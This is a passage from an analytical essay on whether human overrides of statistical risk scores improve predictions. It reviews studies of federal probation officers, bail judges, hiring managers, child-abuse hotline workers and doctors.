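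The expected gain from context is an average over all the ways the facts might relate to the truth. In some of these, one fact reverses the meaning of another, and context is worth a lot. Under the model's assumptions, though, the patient can't tell beforehand whether theirs is such a case. Iakovlev and Liang also prove that the expected gain vanishes even for the patient who benefits most from context, which matters to a hospital because a single harmed patient could sue it.

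Suppose an algorithm uses 90% of the facts about a person, a human evaluator uses 10%, and the person wants an accurate assessment. Under a mild condition on how much the person values accuracy, the algorithm is the better choice whenever there are at least 14 facts. With exactly 14, the human uses one fact chosen to suit that person, while the algorithm uses twelve that were not. Because the algorithm uses more facts, the human is the better choice for people who benefit when the evaluator knows less, such as a risk-averse worker whose pay equals the evaluation.

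Iakovlev and Liang point out that the model also describes a manager who supervises an algorithm. The standard facts are then the algorithm's inputs, and the value of context is how much its predictions would improve if it could also use the facts the manager finds. Under the same assumptions, the improvement is usually small.

A broken leg violates the first assumption, because everybody knew how a broken leg affects plans for an evening out before Professor X had one. Iakovlev and Liang give a similar example of a patient who lived near Chernobyl at the time of the 1986 disaster and wants a thyroid assessment. In their numerical case, a patient's true score lies between 0 and 1 if one particular fact is present and between −1 and 0 if it is absent. Learning that the fact is present moves the estimate from 0 to 0.5, however many other facts there are. Context can also remain valuable if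 only a few facts matter and one conversation can cover them all.

Once the evaluator has used the facts with known meanings, the theorem applies again to the remaining facts. So it supports overriding a formula because of a fracture, but counts against overriding it because of a feeling that something odd about a patient must be significant. Meehl reached much the same conclusion by asking where our confidence about broken legs comes from.

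The theorem weakens the case for overrides, because the facts that justify an override are the ones whose meaning people know beforehand, and a formula's maker could write many of those in as stop questions. The strongest reply is that the model omits information only a person can obtain. For example, a patient may tell a doctor something that privacy rules keep out of a database. But the model also assumes that the human evaluator always draws the right conclusion from what the patient says, and real evaluators sometimes draw the wrong one.

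### The actuary's final word

The comparisons so far are all based on counting successes over many cases. Recht argues that this choice decides in advance whether formulas or experts win, and calls it "a rigged game".

A rule that uses only recorded facts has to make the same prediction for everyone for whom those facts are identical. The best prediction for such a group therefore depends only on how many of its members have the outcome and on how predictions are scored. The Brier score, for instance, squares the gap between the forecast probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0, so the best forecast is the share of the group with the outcome. Past frequencies are the natural estimate of that share. A table of them will therefore be hard to beat if the future resembles the past and everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average score. Recht calls this "metrical determinism",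 meaning that the choice of measure fixes the best procedure.

The proof is sound, but it covers only cases where both sides have the same facts. Someone who knows about the broken leg can sort people more finely than the formula does, and the benefit is included in the averages. In the agency with a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the staff make 100 more correct predictions than the formula. Most of the studies that Grove and Meehl pooled gave the experts extra facts, so the experts could have beaten the formulas under this scoring, but they usually didn't. The proof also concerns the best possible rule, whereas Burgess just counted factors and Wittman set the weights by judgment. The experts' poor record is therefore evidence about how well experts predict, and Recht goes too far in calling the formula's superiority true "almost by definition".

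Even a modest insight can improve an average score. Suppose the right forecast for patients like Jones is .54. Under the Brier score, staff who change the formula's .75 to any number between .33 and .75 improve on it, without having to show that most such patients fail. They do worse if they lower it past .33, to .25 for example. A clinician who has noticed something real but inconclusive does better to adjust the forecast than to reverse it, wherever the decision allows an adjustment.

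Recht also argues that averages are the wrong thing to care about, because the people affected by a decision care more about what happens to them. This objection is older than Grove and Meehl's article, which used the two revolvers to answer it. Recht quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who argued in 1942 that a delinquent from a broken home does not have an 80% chance of reoffending just because 80% of such delinquents do. In Allport's view, this delinquent will either certainly reoffend or certainly not. Recht also quotes the statistician Bradford Hill's reply to doctors who made a similar point ten years later. Hill said that if every patient is unique, doctors can't learn from their earlier patients either.

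The agency's figures show why the people it assesses should care about averages. When staff raise false alarms in 1% of ordinary cases, they rescue 180 people with broken legs and help about 100 others by luck, but they also spoil correct predictions for about 898 other people. Before the assessment, a person with no known broken leg can't tell which group they will end up in, and has good reason to prefer the formula.

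Recht's argument is stronger when he asks whether the score measures what matters. The mathematician Kun (2026), in *irrational decision book review*, lists the conditions a problem must meet to suit a mathematical rule, according to Recht's 2026 book *The Irrational Decision*. The goal must be unambiguous, measurable and stable over time, the people concerned must agree that a mathematical solution is good enough, and the problem must be one that can be stated as optimisation. Predicting a cinema visit easily meets these conditions, but deciding whether to release a prisoner may not, because people disagree about how to weigh the prisoner's freedom against the risk to others.

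That is a reason to let a person decide, but it doesn't show that the person predicts better. Kun largely agrees with Recht but complains that the book never explains what ways of knowing exist beyond formal analysis. If a parole officer does know in some other way that a prisoner is different, the officer's predictions will still turn out right or wrong.

Meehl made this point in the last paragraph of the 1954 book. When a clinician says that a case is different, or that they feel surer this time, Meehl's answer is to count how often the clinician is right on such occasions. If the clinician still does worse than the table, we should ignore the claim, because "always the actuary will have the final word". Recht's paper ends by urging readers to dispute the actuary's final word.

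Meehl's test is fair but can be hard to carry out. Somebody has to record each claimed exception before the outcome is known, and the override can hide the outcome. If staff override a low risk score and keep a patient in hospital, nobody finds out whether that patient would have attacked anyone if released.

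## What happened when officers, judges and managers overrode a score

Agencies that use risk scores often record the score, any change an officer made to it and any later arrest. These records make it possible to carry out Meehl's test, which counts how many claimed exceptions turn out right. The largest count so far comes from the US federal probation service.

### Federal probation officers

Federal probation officers supervise people who have left federal prison or been sentenced to probation. They score each person on the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which has 15 items on criminal history, work and education, drugs and alcohol, social ties and attitudes. The total, from 0 to 18, puts the person in one of four categories (low, low/moderate, moderate or high), which guides how closely the officer supervises them.

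Under federal rules, officers may override the category but should do so rarely. The rules list four kinds of people whose category an officer may change: those convicted of sex offences, those with a pattern of persistent violence, those with severe mental illness, and young people with long criminal records. An override for any other reason is called discretionary, and the officer must justify it in writing. A supervisor must approve every override.

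Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, followed 259,571 people for 24 months after their first PCRA assessment, between 2012 and 2017. Officers overrode the risk category for 27,480 of them, or 10.6%. They lowered it for about 250 of these people and raised it for the rest.

The simplest check is whether the overridden people turned out to be as dangerous as the officers thought. Within 24 months, 15.0% of them had a new arrest, against 18.9% of the whole group. That comparison is a little unfair to the officers, because nearly half of the people they overrode had started in the low category. The AUC gives a better test. Cohen and colleagues calculated it for the overridden people alone, first with their original categories and then with the adjusted ones:

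| Type of override | People | New arrest within 24 months | AUC of original categories | AUC of adjusted categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex offence (policy) | 12,321 | 13.6% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other listed reasons (policy) | 1,931 | 23.8% | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 15.0% | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All overrides | 27,480 | 15.0% | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Most of the damage comes from the sex offence overrides. In these cases, officers moved 93% of people into the high category whatever their score, so the category did little to separate them by risk. But this is weak evidence about whether people can spot a broken leg, because the officers were mostly applying a blanket policy. The policy came from a belief that a general tool might not work for people convicted of sex offences. Later research found that the PCRA does predict new arrests for this group, and that many of them are arrested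 less often than other people under supervision. The federal service has since changed the policy, and officers must now complete a thorough background investigation before they assign these people a supervision level.

The study counted arrests of any kind, but the officers may have been worried about new sex offences in particular. A smaller Canadian study of 388 young offenders, which Cohen and colleagues summarise, counted sexual reoffending separately. Officers there had overridden the scores of 74% of the youths with sexual offences, always upwards, and the overrides made predictions of sexual reoffending worse too.

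### The discretionary overrides

The 13,228 discretionary overrides are the closest these records come to broken-leg claims. In each, an officer decided that the score left out something about a particular person, wrote down what it was and persuaded a supervisor. The adjusted categories still ranked people less accurately than the original ones, though the drop from 0.67 to 0.63 is modest.

The AUC can miss good calls about rare cases, so it is worth looking at the arrest rates underneath. Cohen and colleagues matched most of the overridden people with others who had similar scores and were of similar age, sex and race in the same court district, but whose category the officer had left alone. The published regression figures allow a rough calculation of how often these matched people had a new arrest:

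| Category given by the score | New arrests, people with a discretionary override | New arrests, matched people left in that category |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.4% | about 6.5% |
| Low/moderate | 20.6% | about 17% |
| Moderate | 29.3% | about 27% |

In every row the overridden people did slightly worse than their matches. The officers may therefore have noticed something real, although the gaps are small and the right-hand column comes from rounded figures. But they reacted far too strongly. They moved about three quarters of the overridden low-risk people up to low/moderate, where about 17% would normally have a new arrest, and moved the rest higher still. The actual rate for the whole group was 7.4%, much closer to the rate for the score's category than to the rate for the officers'. The score's category was also closer in the other two rows.

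Staff would make the same mistake if they lowered Jones's figure from .75 to .25 when it should have been .54. Four broad categories make this mistake easy, because staff can't adjust a rating by less than a whole category.

The few downward overrides look better. Officers moved 175 people from a higher category to low, and 9.7% of them had a new arrest. Their scores predicted a rate of at least 17%, so the officers' category was more accurate. The 9.7% is only 17 arrests, so luck may have played a part. But an officer who lowers someone's category risks being blamed for that person's next crime, and may do it only when the evidence is very good. If so, these 175 cases are closer to what Meehl had in mind than the thousands of upward changes.

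### The reasons officers gave

Cohen and colleagues were able to classify the written reasons for 11,502 of the discretionary overrides. Officers could give more than one reason. The most common was a drug or alcohol problem (25.1%), followed by mental health problems (14.2%), failure to comply with supervision (12.4%) and a history of or tendency towards violence (12.4%). The next most common were past sex offending (9.8%), criminal history (9.6%), being new to supervision (9.5%) and electronic location monitoring (8.9%).

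None of these reasons is much like a broken leg. More than half concerned things that the PCRA already counts, such as drug use and criminal record. An officer who raises someone's risk category because of a drug problem has therefore counted the problem twice. Cohen and colleagues think officers may be saying that the PCRA gives these facts too little weight. That is possible, but it would apply to everyone with a drug problem, so the agency could test it on its own records and correct the points table. Many people must be new to supervision at their first assessment, so that reason can hardly identify an exception.

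In a further 36% of the discretionary overrides, officers gave reasons that belonged on the policy list, such as mental illness. They could have ticked a box for these but wrote long accounts instead. Some overrides had nothing to do with prediction. For example, location monitoring makes more work for the officer, and a higher category allows time for it. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, an earlier study by Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten of 58,524 people in the same system, found a similar mix of reasons. Officers in that study also cited employment problems, which the PCRA already scores, and the collection of fines, which again looks like a matter of workload.

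Requiring officers to write a justification and get it approved did not limit overrides to rare and decisive facts. Developers of risk tools advise officers to override no more than 10% of scores, and perhaps no more than 2% or 3%. Discretionary overrides alone were 5.1%. We can't easily tell how many more there would have been without this requirement.

### Other risk tools in Canada and Ohio

Studies of other tools mostly agree with the federal result, which makes it less likely to be peculiar to one agency. Cohen and colleagues summarise several that used the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI), a widely used risk and needs assessment. Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo studied 26,150 offenders in Canada in 2012. Officers raised the risk level for 14.9% of them and lowered it for 1.6%, and the adjusted levels predicted every measure of reoffending less well. They reported a similar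 decline in 2015 for both Aboriginal and non-Aboriginal offenders. The second sample is almost the same size as the first and uses the same tool, so the two results may not be independent. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* looked at the Ontario version of the tool. Staff there overrode 15.4% of scores, raising the risk level in 94.1% of those cases, and the adjusted levels generally predicted worse.

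The results of these studies could reflect caution. Officers who nearly always raise risk levels will make a ranking worse even if they are good at noticing exceptions, because they are not really trying to rank people. *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk* (Guay and Parent, 2018) provides a useful check on this explanation. Staff overrode only 237 of 3,646 Canadian offenders' scores (6.5%), and 144 of those changes were downwards. The AUC among the overridden people still fell, meaning that the staff's changes ranked them less accurately than the original scores did. The size of the loss is uncertain with only 237 cases, though, and the good downward overrides in the federal data suggest that direction alone doesn't explain whether overrides help.

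McCafferty's 2015 study of a youth risk tool in Ohio had the mildest result of these studies. Staff overrode about 7% of the scores of 11,008 young people, and the rate varied by county. Predictions were less accurate after the overrides, but the difference was not statistically significant. If McCafferty measured accuracy across all the young people, that is not surprising, because changing 7% of the risk levels can barely change overall accuracy. The result is compatible with overrides doing a little harm or none, but gives no sign that they helped.

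### Whether closer supervision hides good overrides

All of these studies face the same objection. When an officer raises someone's category, the person gets closer supervision, which may prevent the crime the officer foresaw. An override that prevented a crime would then look like a false alarm.

Cohen and colleagues reply that the overridden people had the same overall arrest rate, 15.0%, under the original and the adjusted categories. This does not answer the objection, because both figures cover the same 27,480 people, sorted differently, and would match whatever effect supervision had.

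The matched comparison gives a better answer because people whom officers moved up to high risk and people whose scores put them there should both get the supervision meant for high-risk people. If the officers had been right, the two groups should have had similar rates of new arrests. Yet 21.7% of the people whom officers moved to high risk at their discretion had a new arrest, compared with roughly 37% of the matched people who had scored high. Closer supervision could explain the gap only if it worked far better on the first group than on the second. That might happen if officers are good at picking out people who respond to attention, but that skill is different from predicting who will reoffend.

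Supervision may still have had some effect. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) used records of people released on parole in the state of Georgia between 2013 and 2015. Georgia's risk score runs from 1 to 10, with standard supervision for scores up to 5, high for 6 to 8 and specialised for 9 and 10. Parolees came to officers more or less at random, and some officers override more than others, so whether a parolee got an override depended partly on chance. Assamidanov and Powell compared 8,352 people with scores close to the cut-offs. Raising someone's supervision above the recommended level reduced new arrests, while lowering it made no significant difference.

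This draft paper offers the best evidence in favour of officers' overrides, but it does not establish that the officers spotted exceptions. In the raw figures, 55% of the people whose supervision level officers raised had a new arrest within three years, against 62% of those for whom they followed the score. A difference of that size could arise if closer supervision helps anybody who gets it. To credit the officers' choices, one would need to know that the people they chose benefited more than others with the same score would have. The people they raised had more past arrests for violence than those they left alone (1.32 against 0.92) and had spent longer in prison, but they had fewer drug and property arrests. Georgia's score already counts violent arrests and time in prison. The officers may have been responding to how serious a new crime would be, which is a reasonable concern, rather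 than how likely it was.

The downward overrides in Georgia are also encouraging, because they saved officers' time with no measurable harm. These overrides and the 175 federal cases suggest that officers may do better when they reduce supervision than when they increase it.

### The defendants whom judges kept in jail

Closer supervision can make it hard to tell whether an override was right, and jail makes it impossible. If an American judge jails a defendant before trial despite a recommendation to release them, nobody sees what the defendant would have done if released, so nobody can tell whether the judge caught a real risk or raised a false alarm. The same problem arises when a hospital keeps a patient in.

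Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2025). The records can't show how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. In their 2023 working paper, they found that anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges could be worse than the city's algorithm, depending on whether one assumes that all of these defendants would have behaved well or that all would have behaved badly.

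The city had used a formula for bail since the mid-2000s. The version in use between October 2016 and March 2020 was a points table based on facts such as age, past convictions, pending charges and whether the defendant was on parole or probation. It scored the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6. About 16% of cases received a recommendation to detain, which was triggered by a top score for a new arrest. The judge saw the scores and the recommendation in a report that also contained facts the formula left out, such as a detailed description of the charges, whether the defendant was homeless, and sometimes a pretrial officer's note of aggravating circumstances. Judges usually decided before the hearing, which lasted under five minutes.

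Judges overrode 18% of the formula's recommendations. They jailed 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

Angelova and colleagues used the court's rota to make up for the missing outcomes. About 60 judges took turns, and a defendant's judge depended on the shift. Defendants arrested at the same time and place were therefore assigned to judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of people. The judges released widely different shares of defendants, from just over 70% to more than 95%.

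The formula would release about 84.5% of defendants. Judging it requires knowing how many of them would miss court or be arrested if all of them went free. If one judge had released every such defendant they saw, that judge's records would give the answer for everybody, since the judge's defendants were a fair sample. No judge did so for every group, but many came close. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate for this group against the misconduct rate of the people the judge released, then drew a straight line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. The line gives a misconduct rate of 13.8% for the group. For all defendants, the same method gives 14.7%. Repeating it for other cut-off scores gives the misconduct rate the formula would achieve at any release rate the judges used.

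The last step is to compare each judge with the formula at that judge's own release rate, so that judges don't look better or worse just because they release fewer or more people. A judge who overrides the formula only to be more lenient overall, and still releases people in order of their scores, gets exactly the formula's result. Any difference comes from ranking defendants differently.

### How the judges did

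At the same release rates, the judges' decisions led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the formula's decisions would have, an increase of about 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the formula when they overrode it and 10% did better.

They also compared the judges with releasing defendants at random, which would give a misconduct rate of 14.7%, the rate for defendants in general. A judge with any ability to pick out the riskier defendants should do better than that, but nearly 70% of the judges did worse. The average rate among the people the judges released was 15.9%, so the city would apparently have had a lower misconduct rate if it had released everyone. The 70% figure is uncertain, with a margin of error from about 40% to nearly all the judges. The finding that most judges did worse than the formula is much firmer.

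The comparison depends on extending a line beyond the data, but the extension is short for the groups that matter most, because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score. When Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed both the worst and the best outcomes for the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the formula. The result also held when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, and when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests, so a judge's focus on violence would not explain it.

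The law in this city let judges consider only the risk of misconduct at this stage. They may have pursued other goals anyway, but the results were similar for defendants of different races, ages and education, and for serious and minor charges.

Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for chance, so the better judges were not simply lucky. They overrode the formula about as often as the others and were no more experienced. The only trait that distinguished them was that fewer had worked in law enforcement.

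### What the better judges did with private information

Angelova and colleagues put judges who were very likely to be worse than the formula in one group and the rest in a "high-skill" group, which therefore includes some judges whose advantage is doubtful. The judges' performance may have depended on how they used the facts that the formula records or on how they used private information. To separate the two, the researchers trained a model for each group to predict its release decisions from the recorded facts alone. The two models performed almost identically, and both were slightly worse than the city's formula. Both groups evidently gave the recorded facts similar weight and made similar mistakes with them.

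The rest of the difference came from how the judges departed from their own habits. The high-skill judges did better than the models of their own decisions, which suggests that they were using accurate information missing from the recorded facts. The low-skill judges did worse than their models, and would have made better decisions by following their usual pattern and ignoring whatever else struck them about the case.

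Some of the facts that influenced the low-skill judges were in the reports. These judges were much less likely than the others to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more likely to release people with aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult, which did predict it. The low-skill judges added 3.5 points of misconduct, and a model that included the extra facts in the report accounted for only 1.0 of them. Most of the rest seems to be inconsistency, where the same judge treats similar defendants differently for no reason found in the records.

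Judges were inconsistent partly because they reacted to shocking cases. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a murder, rape or other violent felony while on pretrial release, judges lowered their release rate by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts. The later defendants had no connection with the crime, and usually a different judge had released the person arrested for it. Low-skill judges accounted for the fall. Their release rate was about 12 points lower by the second shift and back to normal by the fourth, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary of the research. High-skill judges hardly reacted.

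This mostly affected defendants with low scores and non-white defendants, whose release rate fell by 10 points while that of white defendants barely changed. Misconduct among the people the judges released didn't improve. A judge in this position probably feels that something in the new defendant's file has become alarming, but this is a false exception because the alarm came from another defendant's case.

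Angelova and colleagues also asked the judges what they paid attention to. Both high-skill and other judges reported giving similar weight to the recorded facts, but the high-skill judges said they cared less about demographic facts such as race and more about mental health, drug problems and the defendant's finances. This is weak evidence because only 28 judges answered, the differences are barely distinguishable from chance, and people can't always describe accurately how they decide. The question also concerned only when to ask for money bail, which is narrower than whom to release.

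The survey describes ordinary predictors that are common among defendants, such as a drug problem or a shortage of money, so even taken at face value it does not show people catching broken legs. Federal probation officers cited drug problems and mental illness most often when they overrode the PCRA, and their overrides made its ranking worse. The PCRA already counted drug problems and the bail formula did not, which may be why considering them helped in bail decisions but misled the probation officers. Angelova and colleagues suggest putting the useful facts into the formula.

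Another explanation for the good judges' results resembles the objection about closer supervision. High-skill judges were 9.3 percentage points more likely to order drug or alcohol treatment or similar conditions, and 12.8 points more likely to order supervision before trial. Low-skill judges were 9.9 points more likely to require money for release. If treatment and supervision reduce misconduct, some of the better judges' advantage came from helping the people they released. That would be a good reason to have such judges, but it has little to do with noticing facts a score missed.

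Still, the 10% show that a person with a formula can beat the formula alone, even in hearings this short, and that the average can hide this. But a court can't use these estimates to decide which judges to trust, because the estimate for any single judge is too noisy, and a judge's background is almost no help.

### A trial in Wisconsin

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to contradict these results. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests. In each case the judge chose between releasing the defendant on a promise to return and requiring cash bail. In a random half of cases, the judge also saw the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a formula based on age and nine facts about criminal history.

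When the judge could not see the recommendation, the judge's decision differed from it in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing it made the judge agree about 5.6 percentage points more often, but the judge's decisions did not become more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues then estimated what would have happened if the formula had decided alone. It never did, so they could only calculate upper and lower limits, but these were narrow enough to show that the formula would have required cash bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did. It would not have missed significantly fewer people who were later arrested.

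Here the judge looks better than the formula, but the comparison differs from the one in the mid-Atlantic city. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the formula at the same release rate, while Ben-Michael and colleagues took the PSA's recommendations as they stood, and these were harsher than the judge's decisions. The judge may have known better than the formula's designers how much risk is worth taking, without knowing anything special about individual defendants. If so, the county should move the threshold for everybody, which is the same remedy as for the psychiatrist who thought an 8% risk too high.

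The judge may also have been spotting exceptions, but the judge's overrides of the recommendation showed no clear sign of it. The results are interim, come from a single county, and cover about 40% of the cases in the trial. They give good reason not to hand decisions to a badly set formula, but weaker evidence that the judge can pick out the cases where a well-set one fails.

Albright (2025) offers one possible reason why the judge would follow a recommendation more often without becoming more accurate. In a natural experiment, bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A recommendation for leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. This fits the idea that a judge is less exposed to blame for a release that the formula recommended. Fear of blame would also help to explain why probation officers nearly always override upwards. If things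 go wrong, an officer who followed a low score can cite it in defence, but one who lowered a high score cannot.

### Hiring managers

The evidence from hiring for call centres and similar jobs points the same way as the evidence from criminal justice, which may be a special case because a mistake there can end up in the newspapers. Hiring managers face much less of that pressure. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that employed low-skilled service workers and introduced a job test at different times in different locations. The test gave a recommendation about each applicant, which managers could overrule.

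People hired after the test was introduced stayed in the job about 15% longer, a useful gain in work with high turnover. The firms also face the missing-outcome problem, since nobody learns how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. Hoffman and colleagues therefore compared managers who had similar pools of applicants but differed in how often they appeared to hire against the test's recommendations. Managers who appeared to overrule the test more often ended up with worse workers, whereas they should have ended up with better ones if they were acting on useful knowledge about applicants.

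Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often make exceptions out of bias or error. But length of stay is only one measure of a good worker, and a manager might reasonably prefer someone brilliant who leaves after six months. The comparison is also between managers, so it shows that those who make many exceptions make too many, but not whether a manager who made two or three a year would be right about them. This pattern is what one would expect from the arithmetic of false alarms, with a few good exceptions hidden among many bad ones.

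Medicine is a partial exception to the trend. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Abaluck and others of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Most of the doctors' departures from the treatment guidelines had no measurable justification, and many doctors did no better than chance. But Angelova and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Finkelstein and others, which found that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less often than other patients do. Doctors presumably want the best for their own families and know a great deal about them. If expertise explains the difference, some departures from a rule are well informed.

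## Cases where people caught what a score had missed

Most of the officers, judges and managers who overrode a score seem to have made predictions worse, but averages like these can hide a few people who noticed something the score had missed. Testing whether people notice a score's mistakes requires cases in which the score was clearly wrong. A software fault at a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania created such cases.

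### A fault at a child-abuse hotline

In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse and neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016 they have also seen a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST). One model in the tool estimates the chance that the county will place a child in foster care, and another the chance that someone will report the child again. The tool turns each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and displays the highest score for any child in the report. If a child's foster-care score is 18 or more, the tool flags the report for "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to turn it away.

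The models use county records such as past welfare cases, criminal history and behavioural health care. Some time after the launch, the county discovered that some live database queries had been returning zeros instead of the true values, so the displayed score was sometimes wrong, though usually only slightly. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the displayed scores with the scores the tool should have shown for 11,802 reports in which the workers had a choice.

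The workers' decisions followed the correct score more closely than the displayed one. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60% to investigation if the correct score was higher, and around 30% if it was the same or lower. When a report should have carried the mandatory flag, they were about equally likely to investigate it whatever score they saw, even if the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low. The investigators who visited the families tended to agree with the call workers. In the 11 to 15 band, they opened a case for more than half of the families whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

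Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. Except in the top band, they treated overscored families much like correctly scored ones. They investigated 57% of the reports that the tool flagged as mandatory only because of the fault, compared with 66% of all reports flagged as mandatory, so their rejections were only a little better than indiscriminate. Some of their rejections of correct flags may have been sound, since a correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a family.

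### What the workers could see

The workers had the caller's account, and they could open the county's database, where the family's history was still correct. The fault affected only the values used to calculate the score. The tool displayed the score without those values. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that listing them might have exposed the zeros, but might also have persuaded workers not to check the database. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and nobody knows whether people hired later would do as well.

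The data fit about equally well whether workers realised that a score was wrong or just kept reading the records for themselves. Even before the launch, workers were more likely to investigate the families to whom the tool would have given high scores. Workers who relied on their own reading would therefore have followed the correct score to some extent without ever suspecting the displayed one. That still protects children, but it depends on someone reading every file independently, which is a different skill from spotting exceptions.

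The same researchers reanalysed the records in a longer paper, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), allowing for the type of allegation, the time of year and the individual worker. When the fault removed a mandatory flag that should have appeared, the odds of an investigation fell by about a fifth, so the tool did mislead workers a little.

The reanalysis also weakens the main result, because the fault did not affect families at random. Among families with the same correct score, the odds of an investigation were about 70% higher if the displayed score was too low than if it was right. A low score gives workers no reason to worry more, so the underscored families must have differed in some other way that worried them. These families may have had longer histories with the county, since replacing a number with zero changes the score only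 if the number wasn't already zero. Part of the gap between 60% and 30% may therefore come from the kind of family the fault affected.

Like the drinking that the psychiatric patient denied, these were input errors rather than broken legs. The remedy is to correct the input and rerun the formula. Comparing the live inputs with the stored records every night would probably have exposed the zeros without anyone reading a file.

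People who can correct a score's inputs can also distort them. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions in the United States, most of them in Virginia. Officers there have to justify a formal override to the court in writing, but many admitted to influencing the score without leaving such a record. For example, Virginia's formula counts defendants as employed if they work at least 20 hours a week. One officer said he didn't care whether they paid tax on the income, because he thought the question was meant to show whether work structured their time. He may well be right, but if other officers read the question differently, the same defendant will get different scores in different offices.

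Judges in Maryland handled mistaken recommendations less well. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Bushway and others of cases in which someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence. For violent offences, the judges tended to follow recommendations that were too low and discount those that were too high. The hotline workers were better at resisting scores that were too low. Perhaps people correct a formula most readily when its error conflicts with what they were already inclined to do.

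### Later studies of the same tool

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, watched the hotline staff at work and asked them why they disagreed with the tool. In one case, a judge had told the county to look into a family after the child appeared at a juvenile probation hearing. The family had many earlier reports and had used public behavioural health services more than 50 times, and the tool gave the case a score of 20, the maximum. The caseworker wanted to turn the report away because investigating the home would be no use with the child already locked up.

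This case is the closest to a broken leg in any of the hotline studies. Anyone can confirm that a child is in custody, and it takes no theory to conclude that the child isn't at home. But, as with the defendant in intensive care, the fact changes what is worth doing more than it changes the forecast, since the tool may have been right that somebody would report this family again.

The workers' other reasons were more ordinary. One complained that the tool ignores what the caller alleges, even if the report says "Dad killed Mom in front of the kids". Another overrode a recommendation not to investigate, because the report accused a mother of withholding her daughter's prescribed mental health medicine and someone had made a similar report before. These allegations matter a great deal, but every call contains an allegation, so a formula could include a rating of its seriousness. Six caseworkers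 and three supervisors also thought the tool scored families too high if they had long public records and too low if they used private services. If they are right, the county should change the formula for all such families.

Whether the workers' decisions were more accurate than the tool's depends on which version of the county's data one uses. Cheng and colleagues first reported that 51.0% of decisions would have been accurate if the county had followed the tool alone, compared with 46.5% of the decisions workers made with its help. The county then supplied a corrected dataset and advised the researchers to select cases differently. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports 48.4% accuracy for the tool alone and 50.4% for the workers. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data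 show which is more accurate.

These figures also count a decision as accurate if it matches the outcomes the tool tries to predict, but an investigation can affect whether a child goes into foster care. The workers were trying to judge something broader, including whether a child was in danger now. One result still held after the data changed. Following the tool alone would have meant investigating 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 points, while the workers' decisions left a gap of 7.1 points.

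There is stronger evidence that the tool improved the workers' decisions than that the workers improved on the tool. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compared decisions before and after the launch, using later removals from the home to identify mistakes. After the launch, workers missed fewer children whom the county later removed, mainly among high-risk reports. They also investigated fewer families unnecessarily, mainly among low- and medium-risk reports. Both improvements held for Black and white children. But the study compared workers with the tool to workers without it, and the tool has never made these decisions alone.

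Two studies suggest how a score might help people use what they know. At another agency, Grimon and Mills randomly gave child protection workers access to a risk score. As Rittenhouse and colleagues summarise the trial, access to the score led to fewer children going to hospital with injuries, possibly because it freed workers to concentrate on other parts of the allegation. Grimon and Mills also report in *Better Together?* (2025) that the score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the workers disregarded scores in the middle of the range, which is sensible if those scores hardly favour either decision.

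### Doctors who sense that something is wrong

*Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) reports a version of Meehl's test with family doctors and community paediatricians in Flanders, Belgium. The doctors saw 3,890 children who had been ill for no more than five days. At the end of each consultation, they noted whether the child's history and examination suggested a serious illness, and whether they had a "gut feeling" that something was wrong, even if they couldn't tell why. Hospital records later showed that 21 of the children had been admitted with a serious infection.

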